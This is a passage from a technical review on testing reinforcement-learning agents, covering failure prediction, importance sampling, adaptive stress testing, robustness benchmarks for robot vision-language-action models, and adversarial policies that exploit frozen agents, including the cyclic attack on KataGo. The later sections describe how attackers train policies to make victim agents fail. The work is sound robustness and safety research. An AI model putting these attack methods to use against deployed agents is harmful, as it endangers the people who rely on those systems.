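The predictor can identify the most dangerous situation even if it misjudges the finished agent's overall reliability. Suppose the true probability of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ depends on the situation and $h$ on the version of the agent. An error in $h$ then multiplies all predictions by the same factor, so the most dangerous situation still ranks first.

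The savings were large. Each figure is the median over five agents, so the columns do not divide exactly:

| Task | Random episodes per failure | Selected episodes per failure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid, measured in hours of computing and including the time to train the predictor. Simply rerunning the situations that had caused failures in training often beat random testing too, but one of the five humanoids passed all of those situations and still fell from other poses.

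All this assumes that earlier versions fail in related ways, which Corsi and colleagues' moving regions seem to contradict. One possible explanation is that a sharp bend is difficult for every version of a driving agent, whereas their grid had no difficult cells, so failures there depended only on chance differences between networks.

Later data suggest that the assumption is partly true. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also started from the training logs of three agents, but reran most of the recorded situations with the finished agents. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the outcomes changed, but most of the recorded outcomes were successes. Among the recorded failures, roughly 60 per cent in a parking task, 59 per cent for a humanoid and 38 per cent in a driving task became successes, though chance differences between runs may account for some of these changes. The finished agents also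 failed in some situations that earlier versions had handled.

*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) addresses this mismatch by training the predictor on a stand-in agent, then continually correcting it with the results of tests on the real one.

### From finding failures to estimating their rate

If testers choose the most dangerous situations, the share of failed tests is a poor estimate of how often the policy fails in ordinary use. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. Testers draw situations from a distribution $q$ that favours dangerous ones and weight each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the distribution of situations in ordinary use. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of tests is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary failure rate, as long as $q$ can produce every situation in which the policy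 can fail.

The choice of $q$ determines how much the estimate varies from one test series to the next. The variance is smallest when $\sum_x p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ is smallest, and this leads to

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}.$$

Uesato and colleagues draw an ordinary situation $x$ and run the agent on it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predictor's output. They weight each failure by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$, count each success as zero, and average over all runs. They then multiply this average by the mean of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many ordinary situations, which they can calculate without running the agent.

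Suppose that 1 per cent of situations are hard and the policy fails in them with probability 0.25, while in the rest it fails with probability 0.0001. The overall failure rate is 0.26 per cent, so 1,000 ordinary tests would include two or three failures. With the selection rule, a third of the tests start from hard situations, and 1,000 tests include about 84 failures. Each failure in a hard situation counts as 2, and each failure in an easy situation counts as 100.

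The method can go wrong if the predictor rates a hard situation as easy. Testers will then rarely select that situation, and the estimate will usually be too low. If they do select it and the agent fails, its large weight makes the estimate jump. Uesato and colleagues reduce this risk with a predictor that gives higher failure probabilities to unfamiliar poses. Learning from weaker agents also tends to make the predictions too high, which is safer than making them too low.

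They checked their estimates against millions of ordinary episodes. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent reliability took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driving agent, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a good estimate has to cover all the ways the agent fails.

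Importance sampling is harder when testers change something at every step rather than only at the start, because the weight of a run is the product of its weights at each step. Over 100 steps, a weight of 1.1 per step gives a total of about 14,000, while 0.9 per step gives about 0.00003. A few runs can therefore dominate the estimate. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses this kind of importance sampling for the four-legged Go2 robot, which fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 ordinary runs.

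Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study failures that come from randomness in an agent's own choices. They change the model's weights to make a failure more common, and limit the change to keep the estimate of the failure's probability stable. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability.

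### Searching for the most likely path to failure

A failure can also result from a series of small disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of a pedestrian. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most probable series that makes a system fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

$$\max_{a_0,\ldots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\ldots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E,$$

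where $E$ is the unsafe set. Here $a$ stands for the disturbances rather than the policy's actions.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a procedure in which a reinforcement learning algorithm chooses disturbances. The simulator applies each disturbance to the system under test, then returns the disturbance's probability and whether the system has failed. The algorithm earns more reward for probable disturbances and for ending in a failure, and it improves its choices over many episodes. The system under test can remain a black box.

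The reward usually contains the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product over all steps into a sum. If distance errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, an error of $z$ metres lowers the reward by $z^2/2$. One error of 10 metres therefore lowers it by 50, while five errors of 2 metres lower it by 10 in total. If either would make the car crash, the five smaller errors are the far more likely explanation of a real crash, and they receive the higher reward.

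In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system and looked for the most likely near mid-air collisions. A variant searches for disturbances that make one system fail but not another, which helps engineers check whether a new version is worse than the old one in some respect.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that nobody can define correct driving precisely enough to verify it. For example, a car might run a red light to avoid being hit from behind by a truck. The paper therefore estimates the probability that, in normal traffic, the shortest time to collision during a simulated drive falls below a safety threshold.

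### Results on current systems

Earlier failure predictors mostly learned from starting situations and their outcomes. Xu and colleagues' *DreamTest* also learns from every step of the training log and builds a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation, the agent's next action and whether the episode ends. *DreamTest* simulates several possible episodes from a new starting situation inside this model and averages their predicted chances of failure.

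Each method could propose 50 tests, and the researchers counted only failures that were not already in the training log. The second column below is the number to expect from 50 random tests if they fail as often as the rerun situations:

| Task | Random tests | Best other predictor | *DreamTest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar (driving) | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

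*DreamTest*'s advantage over the best other predictor was statistically significant in the parking and driving tasks but not in the humanoid task. In the driving task, the other predictor was hardly better than random choice, and *DreamTest* found about twice as many failures. These agents fail in 1 to 13 per cent of episodes, so the search has much less room for improvement than with an agent that fails once in 110,000. It is unclear how well the world model would work for such reliable agents.

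Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. The planner follows a hierarchy of rules instead of using a neural network, but the search treats it as a black box. In the simulations, another vehicle cuts in while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary simulations, but it collided in 94.6 per cent of 300 episodes with disturbances from adaptive stress testing.

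The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, generates many series of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on them and repeats. It produced nine collisions in 300 episodes. Both methods had used 1,000 episodes for training, so their advantage over 2,000 ordinary simulations is somewhat smaller than it looks.

Both methods select errors that cause crashes, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash. The 94.6 per cent came from very improbable errors that followed one general pattern, while the nine collisions involved errors about as probable as those in ordinary simulations. The nine collisions are probably more useful to an engineer who wants to know what might happen on the road.

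### Unrealistic failures and empty searches

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that stress testing tends to produce unavoidable failures and to repeat the same few types. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures. Kuutti and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier study because pedestrians were to blame for most of its collisions.

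If a disturbance puts the vehicle in the losing set before the policy can react, the crash is unavoidable and is not evidence against the policy. Warner and colleagues estimated whether each of nine collisions was avoidable by calculating how hard the truck would have had to brake. In four of them, it would have had to brake harder than it could, and they attribute the other five to the planner. Uesato and colleagues avoided most impossible starts by taking the humanoid's starting poses from runs in which another trained agent had stayed upright.

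A failure can also be avoidable but unrealistic if the assumed disturbances do not match real ones. Warner and colleagues chose a distribution of sensor errors instead of measuring those of an actual sensor. They regard it as an upper limit for a sensor that meets its specification, but they have not compared the simulated failures with real driving. Uesato and colleagues search only ordinary test situations, so every failure they find could have occurred in an ordinary test. This makes the failures more credible, but the search cannot find any outside the test distribution.

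A search that finds no failures proves little. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for single failures usually cover a limited part of the failure space. The humanoid that passed every replayed situation is an example, as is the more robust of Kuutti and colleagues' two networks. In one set of experiments, the first collision came on average after 2,451 of the hostile car's 2,500 training episodes, so a slightly shorter search would probably have found nothing.

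Mapping where failures begin gives more information than listing individual crashes. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) looked for the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations of traffic scenarios and mistakes by a car's object detector. One search evolves the scenarios, another evolves the mistakes, and a simulator tests them in pairs. Simulated pedestrians move at random, so the same pair can end differently each time, and the researchers define the boundary by the probability of a violation. Their method found more distinct parts of the boundary than random search or an ordinary genetic algorithm, but it is not guaranteed to find them all.

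Testers can still get a statistical guarantee by splitting their tests between random and guided ones. If they run 500 of each without a failure, the random tests give the usual bound of 0.6 per cent. The guided tests do not lower that bound without further assumptions about the predictor, but they have a much better chance of exposing a failure if one exists. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest running both methods in parallel, which takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone.

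## What happens when the environment changes

Five hundred tests without a failure put an upper bound on a policy's failure rate only as long as the policy keeps meeting the same mix of situations. Wind, a new camera or a different town changes that mix without changing the network's weights or decision boundary, and a state that was rare in testing can then occur every few seconds.

### From 1 step in 100,000 to 1 in 100

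Suppose a policy keeps a car in its lane, and the car's offset from the centre of the lane follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The policy steers correctly unless the car is more than 85 centimetres left of centre, in which case it steers further left. That threshold is 4.25 standard deviations from the centre, so the car crosses it in about 1 step in 100,000. Now a steady crosswind moves the car's average position 39 centimetres to the left. The threshold is only 2.3 standard deviations from the new average, so the car is beyond it in about 1 step in 100.

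If the policy acts ten times a second and one wrong action in 200 ends with the car off the road, the consequences are:

| | Calm | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the faulty region | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Average time between wrong actions | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds |
| Average time between accidents | 556 hours | 33 minutes |

A 100-hour test in calm weather would have no accidents about 84 per cent of the time, while the same test in the crosswind would have about 180.

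In general,

$$\text{accidents per step} = \sum_s d(s)\,h(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of steps that the car spends in state $s$ and $h(s)$ is the probability that the policy's action there leads to an accident. In the example, the wind changes only $d$. A real crosswind would probably raise $h$ as well, since it pushes the car in the same direction as the wrong steering. Wrong actions would also come in clusters, because each one keeps the car in the faulty region.

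The thousandfold increase depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If large offsets were more common than in a normal distribution, a state that occurs 1 time in 100,000 would lie further from the mean, and the same wind would multiply its frequency by less. A shift can also make a policy safer. Wind from the other side would put the faulty region 6.2 standard deviations away, where the car would almost never go.

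### Where a change can enter

The wind acts on the car's dynamics. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five places where a change can enter, by splitting the probability of a single step into the parts that generate it:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

Here $o$ is the observation, $s'$ the next state and $r$ the reward. The first factor is a separate source of change only at the start of a run, since every later state results from the step before. To compare the five, Wibowo and colleagues changed one at a time in a gridworld, a simple environment in which an agent moves from cell to cell:

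| What changes | Example for the car | Change in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Trips begin in an old town, not on a motorway | The agent starts on the right side instead of at the bottom |
| Observations | A mechanic mounts the camera lower | The agent's view shifts by one cell in both directions |
| Dynamics | The road is wet | Obstacles move by one cell per step |
| Reward | The speed limit drops | Obstacles cost less and moves cost more |
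| Execution of the policy | The network runs on a chip with less precise numbers | The computer rounds the action scores |

A scene that stays fixed during a run counts as part of the starting state, so a new map or a differently coloured table belongs in the first row. For a policy that controls one car, new behaviour by other drivers is a change in the dynamics.

Two changes to an environment can cancel out in the agent's observations. In another of Wibowo and colleagues' examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and otherwise on the right. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but its camera image is mirrored, so it still appears to start on the left with probability 0.7. A policy with frozen weights would choose the same first actions as often as before, but all of them would suit the wrong side.

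### Why a new reward leaves a frozen policy's actions alone

The factor for the action, $p(a \mid s,o)$, does not contain the reward. Training uses rewards to adjust the weights, but afterwards the network receives only observations. Suppose a city lowers the speed limit outside a school from 50 to 30 km/h. A policy that was trained under the old limit and never learned to respond to the sign still drives past at 50. Every trajectory is as likely as before, but the new limit changes which action is right, which moves the correct decision boundary without moving the policy's.

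A new reward moves the correct boundary without changing anything the sensors could record, so comparing new observations with old ones cannot reveal it. Rain also moves the boundary, as in the wet-road example, but it changes where the car stops, which the sensors can record.

A policy that keeps learning does respond, because its next update uses the new reward. This matters for interpreting Wibowo and colleagues' experiments, in which the agents never stopped learning. They trained DQN, PPO and A2C (another common reinforcement learning algorithm) on a grid of 30 by 30 cells with ten obstacles and one target. The change came after episode 250 of 400. The table gives average success rates over five runs, for the 50 episodes before the change and the 150 after it:

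| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| After a change in observations | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| After a change in dynamics | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| After a change in starting position | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| After a change in reward | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| After rounding the action scores | 87% | 82% | 81% |

Moving obstacles harmed PPO the most, and the shifted view harmed DQN the most. Each of these changes harmed the other algorithm less than most changes did. Results varied widely between runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. PPO was still improving when the change came, so a rate above 73 per cent does not mean the change was harmless. Every algorithm did worse under each of the five changes than it did with no change.

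Further learning caused the fall in success rate after the reward change. The penalty for hitting an obstacle used to equal the penalty for 100,000 moves and now equalled the penalty for ten, so the updates did much less to discourage collisions. The first episode after a change shows what the policies did before they could learn from it. Each success rate is an average over the latest 50 episodes, so one episode can lower it by at most 2 percentage points. The new starting position lowered DQN's success rate by the full 2 points, which means that all five runs failed in the first episode. The new reward did not lower it. One episode per run is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the argument.

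### Policies that have stopped learning

For frozen policies, Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed results from two earlier benchmarks. In one, a PPO policy made a simulated cheetah run and earned an average reward of 5,751. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut this to 901 when it affected the observations and to 3,790 when it affected the actions. (The same number need not mean an equally strong disturbance in both places.)

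The other benchmark, RL-ViGen, tested policies for a simulated robot hand under new colours and camera positions. A method called VRL3 succeeded in about 90 per cent of attempts by the end of training. It never succeeded after the colours changed, but it succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts after a mild change of camera position. Another method, PIE-G, succeeded in about 86 per cent of attempts without any changes, 60 per cent under the stronger colour change and 16 per cent under the stronger camera change. Whether either method seems "robust to distribution shift" therefore depends on which change the testers pick.

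### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a much simpler test. An agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach its goal. It trains on a single map and is then tested with the bridge one cell higher or lower.

The researchers trained A2C and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, for a million steps each. An agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, so a successful agent would finish with a positive score. Episodes last at most 100 steps. On the test map, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

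The agents had all the information they needed, because the observation included a number for every cell. But the lava had never moved in training, so the inputs for many of its cells had never changed. Training cannot determine how an action should depend on an input that never varies. When the bridge moved, some of these inputs changed for the first time and altered the action scores in ways that training had never corrected. This would explain why the agents behaved erratically instead of repeating their old route.

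Training on many maps with different bridges would probably have helped. Leike and colleagues ruled it out because the test map would then have been another example of the training distribution. They suggest two other solutions: a policy that senses the lava and reacts to it, or one that keeps as far from the lava as the training map allows. The second could work even if the agent failed to sense the change, provided the change was small.

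An agent that bumps into a wall for 100 steps scores −100, although it is never in danger, so the average scores do not show how often the agents entered the lava.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Much of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best models now complete more than 95 per cent of these tasks under standard conditions, so newer benchmarks change the conditions.

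LIBERO-Plus (2025), one of the first benchmarks of this kind, varied the camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background, sensor noise and the arrangement of objects. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) reports that success fell substantially under such changes.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, cover more of the control loop. They apply 22 changes to the images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its actions or the scene, each at three strengths. Every run contains only one change and has a matching run without it. This gave 13,200 changed runs and 200 clean runs for each of seven models, with these success rates:

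| Model | Clean | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 62.7% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% |

The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, held up best, but it still lost about a third of its successes. AVA-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 had the same clean score and differed by almost 8 points under the changes. The most damaging changes were:

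| Change | Mildest to strongest setting | Share of clean success kept | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering part of the image | 10 to 40% of the image | 32.7% | 22.8 to 44.2% |
| Noise in the gripper's reported position and angle | 1 to 5 cm, 5 to 15° | 39.1% | 29.3 to 50.7% |
| Motion blur | 5 to 15 pixels | 45.9% | 2.3 to 68.6% |
| Delayed actions | 1 to 5 steps | 47.7% | 42.3 to 58.8% |
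| Irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 1 to 3 clauses | 48.5% | 0.4 to 71.7% |

Extra objects on the table did the least harm, and the models kept 78 per cent of their clean success. Covering the image or delaying actions hurt every model, but other weaknesses were specific to certain models. A single irrelevant clause in the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5 per cent of its clean success and AVA-VLA to 1.6 per cent, while the other five models kept 60 to 73 per cent. Even π0.5 kept only 0.5 per cent of its clean success under the strongest motion blur.

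Some losses do not seem to depend on how severe the disturbance is. TBD-VLA, for example, kept about 68 per cent of its clean success rate under both the slightest and the strongest blur. The time limit may contribute to this loss. Chen and colleagues stop every run after 220 steps, whereas Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 for the longest tasks. A robot that reaches the goal a little more slowly could fail under the first limit but succeed under the second.

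### Several changes at once

On a real robot, the lighting, the camera and the wording of the instruction may all differ from training at once. Sawada and Kasahara therefore tested six models on changes to the camera, lighting, starting position, image quality, movements and instruction. They ran each of 400 starting situations seven times, once with each change alone and once with all six together, keeping the size of each change the same across the seven runs. They repeated the whole test at three strengths of change.

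With all six changes at once at the mildest strength, VLA-JEPA still succeeded in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 97.6 per cent of clean runs. UniVLA's success rate dropped to 3.8 per cent under the strongest camera change alone, but stayed at 88.8 per cent under the strongest lighting change. PredVLA, a very small model, could not handle reworded instructions and almost never succeeded with all six changes combined.

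The matched runs also allow a comparison of individual outcomes. Sawada and Kasahara call an outcome an emergent failure if the robot copes with each change separately but fails under all six together, and a compensated success if it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six. For OpenVLA-OFT at medium strength, 13.5 per cent of situations were emergent failures and 13.75 per cent were compensated successes. The two almost cancelled out, so the overall rates did not show that more than a quarter of the outcomes had changed. This share was largest for VLA-JEPA at medium strength, at 34.5 per cent.

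Chance could produce many of these differences even if the changes do not interact. Suppose a policy succeeded with probability 0.95 in every run, regardless of the changes. It would fail at least one of six separate runs in 26 per cent of situations, and would then usually succeed in the seventh. In total, about 29 per cent of outcomes would differ without any interaction.

Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests of the three models that choose actions partly at random and found similar overall rates. Pure chance would also give similar rates, so this result does not rule it out. A better control would be to repeat exactly the same condition and count how many individual outcomes change. In models without randomness, a closed loop that magnifies tiny differences could have much the same effect as chance.

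Separate tests still have some predictive value. From the figures for VLA-JEPA at the mildest strength, one can calculate that it failed under the combined changes in 11 per cent of the situations where it had succeeded under every change separately, and in 27 per cent of those where it had failed under at least one. Failure under a single change is therefore a warning sign, but far from a reliable predictor of failure under the combination.

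### Ignored instructions and a check on real hardware

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy that the researchers trained from scratch. The benchmark has 28 simulated tasks for one or two robot arms and 19 kinds of change. Both models learned from 100 demonstrations per task, and the researchers then ran each task 200 times under each change.

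Even without changes to the environment, success rates were low. ACT averaged 29.2 per cent with one arm and 44.5 per cent with two, while π0.5 averaged 21.2 per cent with one arm and 12.6 per cent with two. Visual changes lowered ACT's success rate three to four times as much as π0.5's, probably because π0.5 had already been trained on many images. Both models performed poorly when the objects started in random poses, especially with two arms. Larger objects made some tasks easier, such as scooping up a banana.

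In the most revealing tests, Morgan and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed it, replaced it with random words or gave the robot the instruction for a different task. When controlling two arms, π0.5 lost 64 per cent of its success after rewording and 91 per cent with random words. ACT's success hardly changed in any of these tests. A robot that completes the original task just as reliably when told to do a different one is presumably ignoring the instruction, as Morgan and colleagues also suggest.

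ACT's apparent robustness to language is therefore a defect. Conversely, part of π0.5's 88 per cent loss with the wrong instruction may have occurred because the robot attempted that instruction instead of the original task.

The researchers also trained an ACT policy on a real robot arm and tested it on five tasks, first with no change and then under each of six changes. They ran 20 trials for each of the 35 combinations. Success rates in simulation accounted for about half of the variation in real success rates ($R^2 = 0.49$). Simulation was better at predicting how much of its original success the policy would keep under a change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to identify the most harmful changes but not to rank changes with similar effects. It is unclear whether the results for π0.5 carry over to real hardware, because Morgan and colleagues tested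 only ACT there.

### What a fall in success reveals

A policy's success rate can fall sharply even if it responds correctly to the change at almost every step. Suppose each of the 220 steps in a LIBERO-MOR run carries the same small chance of a mistake that ruins the run. A success rate of 97 per cent then corresponds to one such mistake in about 7,200 steps, and 62.7 per cent to one in about 470.

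The fall in performance also doesn't show that a decision boundary is in the wrong place. If a patch covers the object that the robot has to pick up, the information may simply be missing, and no boundary could make up for that. Delayed actions make the task harder for any controller. One of the gridworld changes, rounding the scores, does act on the boundary directly. It can alter the preferred action only where the action margin is smaller than the rounding step. Rounding did less harm than any other change for all three algorithms, so small margins were evidently not these agents' main weakness, although a coarser rounding step might have done more damage.

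Finding the cause of a failure takes a test designed for that purpose:

- *Perception.* Dreossi and colleagues' double analysis of automatic braking, described earlier, separates faulty perception from faulty control. Chen and colleagues can tell whether trouble entered through the camera or the position sensors, but not whether the network misread the input or read it correctly and chose badly.
- *Ignored inputs.* Morgan and colleagues' altered instructions test for this directly. Chen and colleagues did something similar by dropping the robot's position readings with a probability of 10, 50 or 100 per cent. Four models, including π0.5 and CogACT, did about equally well at all three settings, which suggests that they make little use of these readings. They still did worse than in clean runs (CogACT kept 71 per cent of its clean success), so that loss probably has another cause. TBD-VLA kept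 only 0.5 per cent when all the readings were missing.
- *A wrong goal.* If the target was always on the right in training, a policy may have learned to go right. Once the target moves, it will skilfully reach the wrong place. None of the three robot benchmarks distinguishes this from clumsiness, because they record only whether the robot completed the task.

The same scoring does not distinguish dangerous failures from harmless ones. A robot that stops because its camera is covered and one that sweeps a mug off the table both fail the task. Corsi and colleagues counted collisions separately from endless loops in their grid game. In LIBERO, a run counts as a success if the objects end up where they should be, so a robot could knock something over on the way and still pass. Chen and colleagues propose adding recovery time, movement quality and partial progress to the score, but measuring safety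 would also require a record of collisions, dropped objects and excessive force.

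## What happens when other agents behave in new ways

The robots in those benchmarks worked alone. A car shares the road with drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and a game-playing policy faces an opponent. When these other agents behave in a new way, they can lead a policy into states it rarely visited in training, even if the sensors, the road and the laws of motion stay the same.

### Other agents as part of the dynamics

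Let $a$ be the policy's action and $b$ the other agent's action at the same moment. Physics determines $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$, the probability that the two actions together lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. But the policy controls only $a$. If the other agent follows a policy $\mu$, the first policy experiences an average over the other's choices:

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

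If the other agent switches from $\mu$ to $\nu$, this average changes by

$$P_\nu(s' \mid s,a) - P_\mu(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \big[\nu(b \mid s) - \mu(b \mid s)\big]\,P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

The physical term $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ is the same before and after, but the dynamics that the policy faces are different.

Suppose a car merging into the next lane succeeds 98 per cent of the time if the driver behind brakes, and 10 per cent of the time if that driver keeps going. In a city where 90 per cent of drivers brake, merging succeeds in $0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.10$, or 89 per cent, of attempts. In a city where only 30 per cent brake, it succeeds in 36 per cent. As on the wet road, the policy keeps its old decision boundary even though the correct one has moved.

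The formula assumes that the other agent acts on the current state alone. A driver who grows impatient also acts on memory, so $s$ would have to include that memory. If the other agent is still learning, $\mu$ keeps changing, and the dynamics change with it.

Once engineers freeze a policy's weights, the same averaging makes that policy part of the other agents' environment, so an attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find behaviour that makes it fail. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set up the problem this way in *Adversarial Policies*, calling the frozen policy the victim and the policy trained against it an adversarial policy. The attacker can influence the victim's observations only through its own moves, whereas the pixel attacks on Atari players altered observations directly. Gleave and colleagues consider a frozen victim realistic because engineers of safety-critical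 systems normally validate a model and then stop training it.

### What self-play leaves out

Many game-playing policies learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Both players affect how often a state occurs, so training gives almost no weight to states that arise only from moves no copy would make. A copy also shares the player's errors. If both wrongly evaluate a position as safe, neither will try to exploit the mistake, and it can persist through millions of games.

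Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a policy that no opponent can exploit in two-player games with a winner and a loser. They add that real training may fail to converge in games that resemble rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Cooperative games offer even less protection, because a partner who shares the reward gains by avoiding the other player's weaknesses, whereas an opponent gains by finding them. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that self-play between partners therefore tends to produce brittle agents.

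### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained to play simulated robot games. Those policies had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. Each robot observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave's team trained their adversarial policies for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victims' training, and rewarded them only for winning.

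The adversarial blocker never stood up. It fell into a contorted position, and the runner usually fell too, without any contact between them. To find out whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced its observation of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. The blocker's win rates were:

| | Runner observes the blocker | Blocker hidden |
|---|---|---|
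| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | at most 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner's view made the runner play worse, as expected, but hiding the adversarial blocker restored its performance almost completely. The adversarial blocker's body was therefore not a real obstacle. This is unusually direct evidence that the failure came from the policy's response to an observation, though it does not show which part of the network was at fault or where its decision boundary lay.

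Blockers that moved at random or not at all were also unfamiliar to the runner, but they won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain this effect. (In a penalty shootout, such opponents did win 30 to 50 per cent of the time.) In You Shall Not Pass, the runner coped with unfamiliar states in general but failed in particular ones that random behaviour hardly ever produces. Finding those states took optimisation, as in the searches for failures described earlier.

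The attack was less effective in sumo, where a player loses by falling. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and one victim toppled over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims it won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. With four-legged "ants" instead of humanoids, the adversary did much worse. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer values in the victim's observation, 15 for an ant compared with 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of values.

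A policy with few inputs can still be unsafe. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a simple simulated world in which robots had full knowledge of a low-dimensional state. A simulated human learned that loitering near a corner made the robots freeze. However, the robots had trained only with a human who moved at random, so they had little chance to learn about a person who stands in the way.

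Retraining a policy against an adversary can protect it from that adversary but leave it vulnerable to new ones. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against an adversarial blocker, the blocker's win rate dropped from 87 to about 10 per cent. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as before, by lying on the ground and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues see some promise in this, because the new adversary had to interfere physically. Training only against the adversary also made the runner lose its ability to play against normal blockers. Including normal blockers in the training largely prevented this, though normal blockers still won 57 per cent of games, up from 48.

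Newer methods direct the attacker's training more closely. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes candidate reward functions for the attacker, and another picks the best after short training runs. The attacker then earns extra reward in states where a random action by the victim would do the most damage. Jiang and colleagues report that this attack succeeds more often than earlier methods.

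### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The humanoid policies were not especially good, so their weaknesses could have come from a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo's network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of its chance of winning. A tree search uses both to try out sequences of moves. Researchers measure search in *visits* per move, roughly the number of times the search evaluates a position.

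Wang and colleagues trained their adversary in games against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. A fixed rule against early passing stopped this attack, so the researchers trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule in place.

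This *cyclic* adversary coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
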